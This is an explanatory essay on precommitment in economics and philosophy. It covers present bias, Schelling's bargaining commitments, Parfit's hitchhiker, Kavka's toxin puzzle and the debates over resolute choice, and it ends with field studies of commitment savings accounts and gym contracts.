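# Precommitment: can people or machines bind their future choices?

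## What is precommitment, and why would anyone want fewer options?

A precommitment is an act that removes a later option, attaches a penalty to it, or otherwise fixes what one will do when the time comes. The usual example is from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that sailors who hear the Sirens sing steer towards them and die. Ulysses wants to hear the song and still get home, so he has his men plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to add more rope if he begs them to let him go.

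Two articles by economists in 1956 started the modern study of precommitment. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used the verb "precommit" for what people do when they expect to abandon their own plans. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described negotiators who gain an advantage by limiting their own choices.

Strotz argues for giving up options that one's later self will otherwise choose, while Schelling argues for giving up an option because other people will act differently once they see it is gone. Both depart from the textbook picture of choice, in which an extra option can do no harm because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it.

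### Intentions, plans, predictions and promises

People use the word "precommitment" loosely. *Precommitments*, an essay on an internet forum, defines it as any commitment about one's own future behaviour, which includes New Year's resolutions and wedding vows. A commenter objected that the standard meaning includes a restriction on future choices. The objection has some merit, because several things that resemble precommitment leave every option unchanged.

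*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) describes a modern Ulysses walking home from the office, where dinner is waiting at home and his friends are drinking at a bar on the way called the Sirens. He may intend to walk past, which is only an aim. He may have a plan, which is firmer. On the account Verbeek takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a plan settles the question, keeps rival options out of later deliberation, and is not easily reopened without new information. Ulysses can still depart from it. He may also predict that he will go in as soon as his friends call out, which gives him a reason to precommit but does not bind him. He precommits if he takes a street that does not pass the bar.

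Unlike all of these, a promise has a second party. Schelling treats it as a commitment to the other side of a bargain, who can release the promiser, so a negotiator who wants to stand firm against an opponent needs a commitment that the opponent cannot waive. A promise may have nothing behind it except the speaker's word, but it is also a precommitment when a court will enforce it, because breaking it then has legal consequences. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Without that right, nobody would have lent the corporation money, even though it looks like a burden once a suit arrives.

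### Three ways to bind

The most direct method is to remove the option. The ropes do this for Ulysses. A time lock does it for a bank by preventing the clerk from opening the vault, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the clerk. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose account Verbeek discusses, defines self-binding as removing options. On his view, an agent commits herself when she acts so that she later has only some of the options she would otherwise have had.

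Another method is to leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) imagine a runner, Rachel, who is about to start a ten-mile training session and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. Their definition of a commitment device covers any arrangement that makes some later choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", so removing an option is the extreme case. The softest arrangements carry only a psychological penalty, such as a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". The penalty has to be large enough to change the person's choice. If Rachel would walk even at a cost of $1,000, she loses the money and still misses the training.

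The remaining method is resolve, the attempt to bind oneself by intention alone, without changing one's options or payoffs. It takes little effort to adopt and is always available, but theorists disagree about whether it binds at all. Elster thinks people choose what they prefer at the moment of choice, so only a change in the situation can hold them to an earlier decision. Verbeek answers that a decision can itself be a reason to act, even after preferences have shifted. *Ulysses' will*, a paper on external constraints, treats arranging constraints on one's own behaviour as an exercise of self-control, but not of willpower.

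### Binding against one's later self

Strotz asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan for spending over time will follow it when free to reconsider, assuming the future turns out as they expected. In general they will not, because of how people discount the future, giving less weight to benefits that are further away. If the weight on a benefit depends on its distance from the present, the weights shift as time passes, and yesterday's best plan may no longer be the best today. This is time inconsistency, in which a person prefers a plan in advance but prefers to abandon it when the moment comes, despite having learned nothing new.

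Present bias is a simple rule that produces it. In a lecture, the economist Laibson (2018) illustrates the rule by giving full weight to everything that happens now and half weight to everything later, whether tomorrow or next month. Suppose a gym visit on Wednesday takes 6 units of effort that day and yields 10 units of benefit on Thursday, while skipping it is worth 0.

- Seen from Tuesday, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so going is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2.
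- Seen from Wednesday, the effort is immediate and only the benefit shrinks, so going is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.

On Tuesday the person wants to go to the gym on Wednesday, but on Wednesday they stay at home, with no new information. A fine for skipping, payable on the spot, can change this. Going is still worth −1 on Wednesday, but skipping is now worth minus the fine, so any fine above 1 gets the person to the gym. (A fine due on Thursday would have to exceed 2, because it also counts only half.) On Tuesday the person expects never to pay the fine, and would give up as much as 2 units that day to have it in place. This fits Strotz's remark that people are often willing to pay for precommitment.

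Impatience by itself does not have this effect. Suppose a person discounts at a constant rate, so that each day counts half as much as the day before. From Tuesday the visit is then worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 10 = −0.5, and from Wednesday −1. This person never plans to go and never has a change of mind. Strotz proved that, in his model, constant-rate discounting is the only kind under which a person who keeps reconsidering will always confirm the original plan. Ericson and Laibson add that people can favor the present without being inconsistent or wanting commitment, and that present bias is a special case of favoring the present.

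Schelling (1982) points out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that people normally want their later preferences to govern, so an expected change of mood is not always a reason to bind oneself. Someone who expects to feel like watching a film tonight books a hotel room with a television. Schelling was interested in the traveller who expects to want the film and for that reason asks for a room without a television. Schelling said he himself would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

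Strotz saw precommitment in many parts of life, including Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, joining the army, and marrying in order to settle down. He admitted to taking his own nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although this meant forgoing interest he could have used. He was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more, and explained this by uncertainty. People who do not know what they will want, or what opportunities will arise, have reason to want more options as well as fewer. The gym fine, for example, is a nuisance to someone who wakes up on Wednesday with a fever. Later experiments support his impression that precommitment is limited, as Laibson (2015) reports that usually only a minority of subjects choose to restrict their own options.

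People who cannot or will not bind themselves can instead use what Strotz called consistent planning. They work out which plans they would carry through and choose the best of those. The gym-goer, for example, would not buy the membership.

A precommitment enforces the earlier self's preference, whether or not the earlier self is right. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one shouting from the mast. The answer is easy with the Sirens, because obeying the Ulysses on the mast would drown everyone. Rachel's case is harder. Bryan and colleagues observe that people forget pain, so Rachel may underestimate what running ten miles is like when she signs the contract, and may be better informed when she wants to walk.

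### Binding against another party

By his own account in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling thought of his version of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years with the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, and kept seeing the idea in negotiations. He described the paradox in 1956, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

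The game of Chicken shows how. Ann and Ben drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If Ben thinks Ann will swerve, he does best to drive straight and gain 1; if he thinks she will drive straight, he does best to swerve and lose only 1. With these numbers, Ben should swerve if he thinks the chance that she will drive straight is above one in ten. He can't tell from the table what chance to assign, and Ann has the same problem in predicting him.

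Suppose Ann locks her steering wheel in the straight-ahead position, in full view of Ben, and cannot unlock it. This removes her option to swerve, the top row of the table. Ben now gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he swerves, and Ann gets 1, her best result. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, which leaves the other driver with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash. Changing a driver's payoffs can have the same effect as removing an option. A driver who is visibly insured against every consequence of a collision has no reason to give way, and the other driver knows it.

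If Ben does not see the lock, he does whatever he would have done anyway. Ann gains nothing, and if he drives straight she gets −10, when with a working wheel she could have swerved and lost only 1. A lock that Ann can undo also fails, because Ben expects her to unlock the wheel and swerve, losing 1 rather than 10, so he keeps going.

Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made before one knows the relevant facts or moves, and *ex post* if it is made after. Ann wants the lock ex ante, but if Ben fails to yield, she wants to be rid of it ex post. A commitment is credible when the other party believes, with good reason, that it will hold even then. Schelling saw the same structure in threats of mutual harm, such as massive retaliation for a small encroachment. The threatener never wants to carry out the threat, but has a reason to bind themselves to it in advance, because a threat that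 works never has to be carried out. Any loophole the other side can see weakens the threat.

Making a commitment irreversible is harder than it sounds. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $18,000, he would gain $2,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he is better off refusing. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet therefore binds the buyer only if reaching the third party is expensive or impossible.

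The two uses of precommitment therefore differ in whether they work in secret. The gym fine works even if nobody else knows about it, while Ann's lock leaves her worse off unless Ben knows about it. Bryan and colleagues use the term "commitment device" only for private arrangements, excluding strategic ones. In the wider sense, a commitment device is any outside arrangement that carries out a precommitment for either purpose, such as a lock, a penalty contract or a delegate with fixed instructions.

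### Parfit's hitchhiker

In one much-discussed case, a person needs to bind their later self because someone else can tell what that self will do. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) supposes that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger, and he offers her a great reward, payable on arrival, for a lift home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can see this too, so he spends the night in the desert.

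*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper that proposes a new rule of rational choice, describes a version of this case in which the traveller is dying and death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, cannot enforce payment there, and detects lies with 99 percent accuracy.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value and gives no weight to what an act is merely evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a good decision as one that aims "for the good and not just signs of the good". Once a traveller who follows CDT has reached the city, she reasons that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened and would only leave her $1,000 poorer. She can foresee this reasoning in the desert, so she cannot honestly say she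 will pay, and the driver leaves without her.

If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest travellers equally often, 1 percent of the time, someone who will pay loses on average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who will not pay loses on average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. With these stakes and equal error rates, the payer loses less on average whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 percent.

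The traveller is in conflict with her later self even though her tastes never change and she does not discount the future as the gym-goer does. Paying is part of her best policy while she is in the desert, but it is a pure loss once she reaches the city, because it can no longer bring about her rescue. CDT permits her to bind her later self while she is still in the desert, because doing so causes the rescue. A contract with a penalty above $1,000 for not paying would work if the driver could see it and trust it. For the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a defender of CDT can approve of cultivating in advance a disposition to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled that box or left it empty before the choice is made, and still call the act itself irrational.

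The traveller may be unable to save her life by simply deciding to pay, without a contract. Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. A traveller who knows that she never acts against her own interest knows that she will keep the money, so she cannot decide to pay, however much she would gain by deciding. The toxin puzzle, about a prize for merely intending to drink something unpleasant, raises the same difficulty. Parfit allows that a trustworthy person, who keeps promises even at a loss, could make the decision and get the lift.

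## Can a person bind themselves just by deciding?

Participants in a 2024 discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, *Is CDT with precommitment enough?*, disagreed about whether people can precommit without outside help. One side held that a past decision is only advice, because a person can still decide differently when the time comes. The other side answered that people do follow plans without reconsidering them, and that they get better at it with practice.

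Both claims could be true, because the dispute combines three separate questions. The first, a psychological one, is whether someone can carry out a resolution when they would now rather not. The second is whether it is rational to do so, given that the decision changed nothing about the options or payoffs. The third is whether others can rely on the resolution, since even someone who can keep it, and has good reason to, may be unable to convince anybody else beforehand.

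### A million dollars for an intention

The toxin puzzle tests resolve alone, because its rules forbid every outside aid. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who presents someone, here called Carla, with a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she does. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she may change her mind once the money is in her account.

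Carla would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars, so the money looks easy to get. Kavka considers how she might try to get it.

- She could intend tonight to drink, and change her mind in the morning. But if that is her plan, she does not intend to drink. At most she intends to intend it.
- Her son, a Pentagon strategist, tells her to bind herself. She could sign away all her assets to her least favourite political party if she fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. Either would work, but the billionaire's contract excludes such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.
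- She could look for evidence that earlier recipients won only when they went on to drink. It turns out that nobody has received the offer before.
- With midnight close, she can grit her teeth and mutter over and over that she will drink.

Kavka doubts that the muttering will help, because he takes an intention to be a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, not a command that one gives oneself. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in the account or not, and drinking cannot change that. Carla will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She can see this tonight, so she cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. Kavka says that reasons for action constrain what people can intend, much as evidence constrains what they can believe.

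Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about exactly what stops Carla from intending to drink. One obvious way to challenge Kavka's argument is to deny that Carla will have no reason to drink. Another is to deny that she must foresee a reason to drink in order to intend it. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem, since the rescue depends on an intention to pay and comes before the payment.

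### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen compared three ways of choosing over time. Extending the gym example shows how they differ. Going to the gym on Wednesday is worth +2 to the gym-goer when she judges it on Tuesday and −1 when she judges it on Wednesday, and skipping is worth 0. On Tuesday she can do nothing, pay 0.5 for a non-refundable booking, or pay 1 for a booking with a friend who will come to her door and make sure she goes. The totals below use her Tuesday values.

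```
Tuesday
 |-- do nothing ................................  0
 |-- book alone (-0.5) -- Wednesday -- go ......  +1.5
 |                                  -- skip ....  -0.5
 |-- book with friend (-1) -- go ...............  +1
```

A naive chooser (McClennen's word is "myopic") picks the path that looks best now without considering whether she will follow it. She books alone, skips the session, and gets −0.5. A sophisticated chooser works backward from the end of the tree. She predicts that she would skip, so she values booking alone at −0.5, hires the friend instead, and gets +1. If there were no friend to hire, she would do nothing, as Strotz's consistent planner does. A resolute chooser books alone, goes because that was the plan, and gets +1.5.

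McClennen defends resolute choice because resolute choosers do better. In this tree, the sophisticated chooser ends up 0.5 worse off because she can't trust herself. But only someone who will actually go on Wednesday, when going is worth −1 to her, can take the resolute path, and on Tuesday a naive chooser may sincerely believe that she is such a person. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also object that strong resolution leaves the agent too little to do at the moment of action, making her resemble "a machine that is locked into the plan".

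Kavka in effect argues that Carla has to be sophisticated. She cannot help looking ahead to tomorrow afternoon, and what she foresees prevents her from forming the intention tonight.

### Keeping a resolution by not reopening it

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) gives the most detailed account of how a person could be resolute. He defines a resolution as an intention meant to defeat desires one expects to have later. He distinguishes revising a resolution, which means changing it, from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while weighing it again. Under temptation, reconsidering usually ends in revision, and Holton compares it to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. A person can also rehearse a resolution, reminding themselves of it and the reasons for it, without reconsidering it. Holton describes willpower as the effort of refusing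 to reconsider.

The psychologist Walter Mischel told children they could have one cookie at any time by ringing a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Almost all children could wait to some degree by the age of six. They did worse when they could see the cookies, even if those cookies were the reward for waiting. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang, made faces or tried to sleep, and occasionally reminded themselves quietly of what they were waiting for.

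Holton also draws on experiments in which self-control seemed to tire like a muscle. People who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolates were available gave up sooner on puzzles. People who had practised exercises such as improving their posture tired less in later tests. This result comes closest to supporting the forum's claim about practice, but it is weak evidence. Holton himself says that it might come from greater confidence, that none of these experiments shows that willpower works by blocking reconsideration, and that the research is not yet secure. In 2016 a joint replication by 23 laboratories found almost no tiring effect. A review of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that it is unclear what it would mean for willpower to be a separate power.

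Some accounts treat a resolution as two intentions, one to do the thing and another not to be moved by temptation. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, asks why the second intention should hold when temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Still, people do sometimes keep a resolution against a strong desire without anything outside them forcing it. The claim that a past decision is "only advice" is therefore too strong if it means that the decision has no influence on what a person later does. How much influence it has is an empirical question.

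It is harder to say whether such behaviour is reasonable. Holton gives the example of a young smoker who wants to give up soon and whom no single cigarette will noticeably harm. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette, but if she has resolved to stop today, smoking it seems unreasonable. Only the resolution differs, so she seems to have created a reason just by deciding. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this bootstrapping and thinks it unacceptable, because if it were allowed, anyone could make any act reasonable by first intending it.

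Holton replies that a resolution gives a reason not to reconsider, which is different from a reason to act. If the smoker does reopen the question, the fact that she once resolved to stop is just one consideration among many and may well lose. But she may be right not to reopen it, because people with a habit of leaving such questions closed generally do better. In lecture notes titled *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) puts the difference in two principles:

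- *Strong link*: do not form an intention if you believe that, were you to reconsider it at the time of action, you should rationally revise it.
- *Weak link*: do not form an intention if you believe that, at the time of action, you should rationally reconsider and revise it.

The smoker's resolution violates the strong principle because she would smoke if she reconsidered at breakfast. It is compatible with the weak principle, provided she has no good reason to reconsider then. If the strong principle is correct, Carla cannot rationally intend to drink. Under the weak principle, whether she can depends on whether she ought to reconsider tomorrow.

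Hinchman (2017) is not satisfied by this or by Bratman's own account. He finds it hard to see how an intention can make it rational for people to follow through if they would drop it on reconsidering, since their view at the time of acting would seem to be the one that counts. He suggests instead that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" by a story in which they understand themselves as taking part.

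### Gauthier's test

Holton argues that a person can protect a resolution by not reconsidering it. The philosopher David Gauthier makes the bolder claim that Carla can fully reconsider after the money is in the bank and still conclude that she should drink.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. One has crops that will be ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready a week later. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he would suffer nothing if he accepted help and gave none. If he always does what is best for him from the moment of choice onward, he cannot sincerely say that he will return the help. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and so won't help him, and each harvests alone.

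Gauthier thinks this shows a mistake about what rationality is, though some would say it is just bad luck for rational people. He proposes to judge a way of deliberating by all the consequences of using it, including the deals it makes possible, and to call an act rational if a good way of deliberating would select it. On this view, a person should keep a commitment if, when the time comes, they expect to do at least as well by keeping it as they would have done had they never made it.

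He arrives at this benchmark, a comparison with making no commitment at all, by ruling out two others. If every sincere commitment had to stand, someone who promised to attend a trivial meeting, forgetting that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview, would have to go. If only well-judged commitments had to stand, a buyer who offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 could take it and then refuse to pay because he had offered too much, and nobody would sell to him. Compared with making no commitment, the promise leaves the first man worse off, so he can skip the meeting. The buyer must still pay, because the object is worth $100 to him.

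Carla passes the test easily. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so it will be rational for her to drink the toxin tomorrow. She knows this tonight, so she can intend to drink it. Gauthier answers those who find this mad by describing a device that straps her to a couch overnight and releases the toxin into her mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, most people would agree that she should use it. Gauthier argues that deciding to drink is a better way to get the same million, since it spares her the night on the couch.

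Gauthier reaches a different conclusion about threats. He supposes that two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and that the one further from the road plans to stop helping, knowing that the other needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The nearer neighbour threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has a ruined lane, which is worse for him than the good lane and extra work he would have had without the threat. He therefore should not carry it out, and once he realises this he cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier had defended the rationality of deterrence in earlier papers and here withdraws that defence.

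Gauthier still allows some threats as parts of a policy. A firm that retaliates against every price cut may lose money on a particular occasion but still be better off than it would have been without the policy. This reasoning cannot justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out, because the harm would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

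The test is ex post, meaning that it uses what the person knows when they act. Parfit (2001) shows the problem with an earlier version, which required only that a disposition had been a good one to acquire. Suppose someone reasonably becomes a person who ignores all threats, to avoid becoming a slave to a man who regularly makes them. In a momentary lapse, the other man then threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Under the earlier version, it is rational to ignore this threat and die. Gauthier moved to the view that acting on a disposition is rational if one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better, which someone about to die because of the disposition can hardly believe.

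### Where regret falls

Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the role of plans in organising a life and coordinating with other people. He agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to stick to a plan against one's present preferences, but he adds the condition that the person will be glad at the end if she sticks to the plan and will regret it if she does not.

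The gym visit meets both conditions, because by Thursday the effort is over and the gym-goer either has her 10 units of benefit or wishes she had them. Drinking the toxin meets neither, because by the next day Carla has the million whether she drank or not, and if she didn't drink she has nothing to regret. So Bratman recommends sticking to a resolution when tempted but rejects drinking the toxin, which Gauthier considers rational.

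Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, attacks Gauthier's reasoning more directly. The "rationalist solution" is the claim that Carla can intend to drink the toxin because drinking it would be rational. Its defenders need a principle that if it is rational to intend an act, it is rational to do it. Levy considers two arguments for this principle. The first is that Carla has promised herself that she will drink. Levy answers that a promise made to get rich imposes at most a practical obligation, which is weaker than her practical interest in avoiding a day of pain.

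The second argument, from Gauthier, is that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course of action than doing neither. Levy agrees, but denies that this settles whether the drinking itself is rational. Gauthier calls the course rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative. By the same standard, the act of drinking should be compared with not drinking, which has the better outcome. Gauthier needs a separate reason to think that each part of a rational course is itself rational, and Levy finds none. Believing this may well be useful, but Gauthier himself accepts that a useful belief can be false.

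On Levy's view, a rational course of action can include an irrational act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells an example from Parfit in which this seems plainly right. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer move him. Taking the drug is sensible, even though what he does under its influence is not. Levy's argument does not show that drinking the toxin must be irrational, but it shifts the burden of proof to Gauthier. Gauthier could still insist that the standard for judging a single act is what is in dispute, but he would then need to show more than that people who accept his standard end up richer.

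The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in May 2025, reports wide agreement about temptation but none about the toxin. Its test case for temptation is Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with 1,001 settings and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings and can never permanently return to a lower one, so if he always takes the next step he ends in agony. Nearly everyone thinks a sound theory of rationality must require him to stop somewhere. As for the toxin, many philosophers find the idea of rationally drinking it so implausible that they count it against Gauthier and McClennen.

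How to explain even the case of temptation is unsettled. Bratman has since moved away from saying that a rational person acts against her current preferences, and suggests that she may be under rational pressure to change them. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve is needed at all. Someone who is surfing the web when she should be writing a memo can always surf for one more second without harm. They argue that she only has to stop in good time, and that it need not matter whether she had planned to stop at that point.

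The table applies four tests to the four cases. The last two entries in the no-regret column and the last entry in the habit column are inferences from the views behind those columns.

| | Judge the act by its own results | Better than no commitment? | No regret afterwards? | Habit of not reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gym on Wednesday** | Stay at home, by Wednesday's weights | Stay at home, by Wednesday's weights | Go | Go |
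| **Toxin, money received** | Do not drink | Drink | Do not drink | Unclear |
| **Hitchhiker, now in the city** | Do not pay | Pay | Do not pay | Pay |
| **Threat that has failed** | Do not carry it out | Do not, unless a worthwhile policy requires it | Do not carry it out | Depends on whether the habit pays overall |

The gym row is a problem for Gauthier's test. If Wednesday's weights are the ones that count, the plan fails, because going is worth −1 and never having made the plan would be worth 0. If the person's life as a whole counts, going wins by 10 to 6, but then it is simply the better act and no special test is needed. Gauthier sets aside changes in a person's priorities in his paper, and his test works best when priorities stay fixed, as they do for Carla and the hitchhiker, while Bratman's condition works best when they shift and later shift back. Neither the test nor the condition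 justifies treating past decisions as binding in general.

The toxin entry under habit is unclear because Holton thinks two good rules conflict there. One favors reconsidering an intention that has already served its purpose, and the other opposes reconsidering when the only motive is the discomfort that the resolution was meant to overcome. Nobody meets enough toxin offers to develop a habit for them, and a person who stops to ask whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. Holton says that if people regularly got life's necessities by intending to undergo some pointless suffering, parents would raise their children to carry out such intentions without a second thought, and this would be perfectly rational.

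### Whether anyone else can rely on it

A scanner reads Carla's intention, Parfit's driver can detect lies, and Gauthier's farmer has a neighbour who is a good judge of sincerity. Gauthier says he is considering only situations in which sincerity serves a person better than deception. Resolve, however strong, is of little use against another party who cannot detect it. When Ann locks her steering wheel, Ben can see the lock, but he could not see a decision to drive straight.

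Holton argues that in cases of exchange, people need both to develop a habit of returning favours without reconsidering and to get others to recognise that they have it. This takes time and repeated dealings, so it works better between neighbours than between strangers who meet in a desert.

Being easy to read is not always enough either. Gauthier gives the farmers a risky version of their deal. If neither helps, the first farmer gets 5 and his neighbour 9. If they help each other, the neighbour gets 10, and the first farmer gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. He learns which only after he has received her help. If he then returns none, he gets 10 and she gets 0. By giving a firm assurance that he will return the help, he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than 5. But if his luck is bad, keeping his word leaves him with 0, less than if he had never given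 it, so under Gauthier's test he need not keep it. The neighbour can foresee this, and her expected return from helping is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. That is less than 9, so she refuses, and both lose a deal they wanted.

A policy covering many such deals can solve this problem, since gains from good deals may outweigh a loss from a bad one. For a single deal, the farmer would have to act on his earlier calculation whatever happened afterwards, which is close to what decision theorists now call updateless choice. Gauthier once held a view of this kind but gave it up because it also requires a person to carry out an apocalyptic threat after it has failed. He concluded that no account of reasons for action can guarantee that a person's life goes best as judged from every point in time.

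## How well do people keep commitments, to themselves and to others?

Locked accounts and penalty contracts do not depend on willpower, so they might work when willpower fails. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) counted thirty-three studies of whether people accept such arrangements, nearly all of them recent. The arrangements often change behaviour on average, but in many trials most of the people who signed up failed to keep their commitment and incurred the penalty.

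### Savings accounts in the Philippines

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank that offered clients a locked account. Clients could withdraw their money only after reaching a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the clients offered the account, 28 percent accepted, and average savings rose by 81 percent.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, points out that this average hides how little many clients saved. Half of those who opened an account never made another deposit, and of the 62 who had set a target amount, only six reached it within a year. The account restricted withdrawals but did not require further deposits.

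John tested a savings account that penalised people who fell behind on their deposits. The 913 people in the study lived in poorer neighbourhoods of two towns in the southern Philippines, and all had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. A bank marketer helped them draw up a savings plan, then offered half of them the chance to make it binding. Those who accepted had to make a fixed deposit every week or two. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, returned their savings and gave the penalty to charity. Clients chose their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal.

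About 27 percent of the people offered the account opened one. By the date set in the savings plans, about four months later, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos (about $10), while the control group had saved an average of 27 pesos. But 55 percent of those who opened the account defaulted, and most of them lost about a day's wage.

Bad luck, such as an illness or a lost job, may explain some of the defaults, but not all of them. It should strike throughout the four months, and 35 of the 63 defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit. The emergencies people reported in a later survey occurred at a rate of about 3 percent a week, too few to account for the defaults. John also found that 80 percent of clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed, and suspects it was too small to keep them making deposits.

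Failure is common elsewhere too. In John's review of earlier trials, 20 percent of people who bet on their own weight loss won the bet, and 34 percent of smokers who staked their savings on quitting passed a nicotine test six months later. The main exception is a trial by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan with data-entry workers in India, who chose a daily target and lost half their pay if they missed it. They met their targets 97 percent of the time, but the penalty was large and the targets were modest. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* suggests that the workers used the contract to stop themselves from going home early, not to produce more than usual.

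### A penalty that is slightly too small

The gym example shows how a person can choose a penalty that fails. The gym-goer gives half weight to anything that comes later (a discount factor of 0.5), so only a fine above 1 gets her to the gym on Wednesday.

Suppose that on Tuesday she believes her discount factor is 0.55. She then expects going to be worth −6 + 0.55 × 10 = −0.5 on Wednesday, so she concludes that a fine of 0.6 will be enough to make her go, and she signs. On Wednesday, going is worth −1 and skipping is worth −0.6, so she skips and pays the fine.

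| Discount factor she believes she has (true value 0.5) | Fine she thinks she needs | What she signs | What happens on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | More than 1 | A fine of 1.1 | She goes |
| 0.55 | More than 0.5 | A fine of 0.6 | She skips and pays 0.6 |
| 0.65 | None | Nothing | She skips and pays nothing |

The person in the middle row ends up worse off than the one below her, even though she knows herself better. She knows that she needs help but underestimates how much, so she misses the visit and pays the fine, while the person who thinks she needs no help only misses the visit.

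She could protect herself by choosing a much larger fine, but a larger fine costs more when something unavoidable happens. If she has a fever one Wednesday in five, a fine of 1.1 costs her 0.22 on average with no benefit, and a fine of 5 costs her 1. In John's model, people therefore choose the smallest penalty they believe will work. Even a slight overestimate of their own patience makes that penalty too small. People who know they are very impatient may not commit at all, because a penalty large enough to work is too risky.

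John's data fit this account fairly well. Among people whose choices between sums of money showed equal present bias, those who reported little temptation were more likely to sign up than those who reported a lot. Among those who signed up, people who reported more temptation chose higher penalties. The evidence is only suggestive, because the second comparison covers just 109 people and self-reported temptation is a rough measure of self-knowledge.

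### Who signs, and whether it helps them

Economists have often taken signing a commitment contract as proof that the signer knows they are inconsistent. Carrera and colleagues tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Someone with no self-control problem has no reason to prefer the second option, yet 49 percent chose it. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64 percent did, and when it was 16, 32 percent did.

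The researchers also offered contracts that paid $80 if the person visited the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Roughly three in ten participants accepted these, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. A desire for self-control can't explain taking both. The participants had not simply misread the offers, because those who expected to make many visits correctly thought they were less likely to succeed under the "fewer" contracts. Some may have misjudged what a contract was worth, or felt they ought to accept whatever the experimenters proposed.

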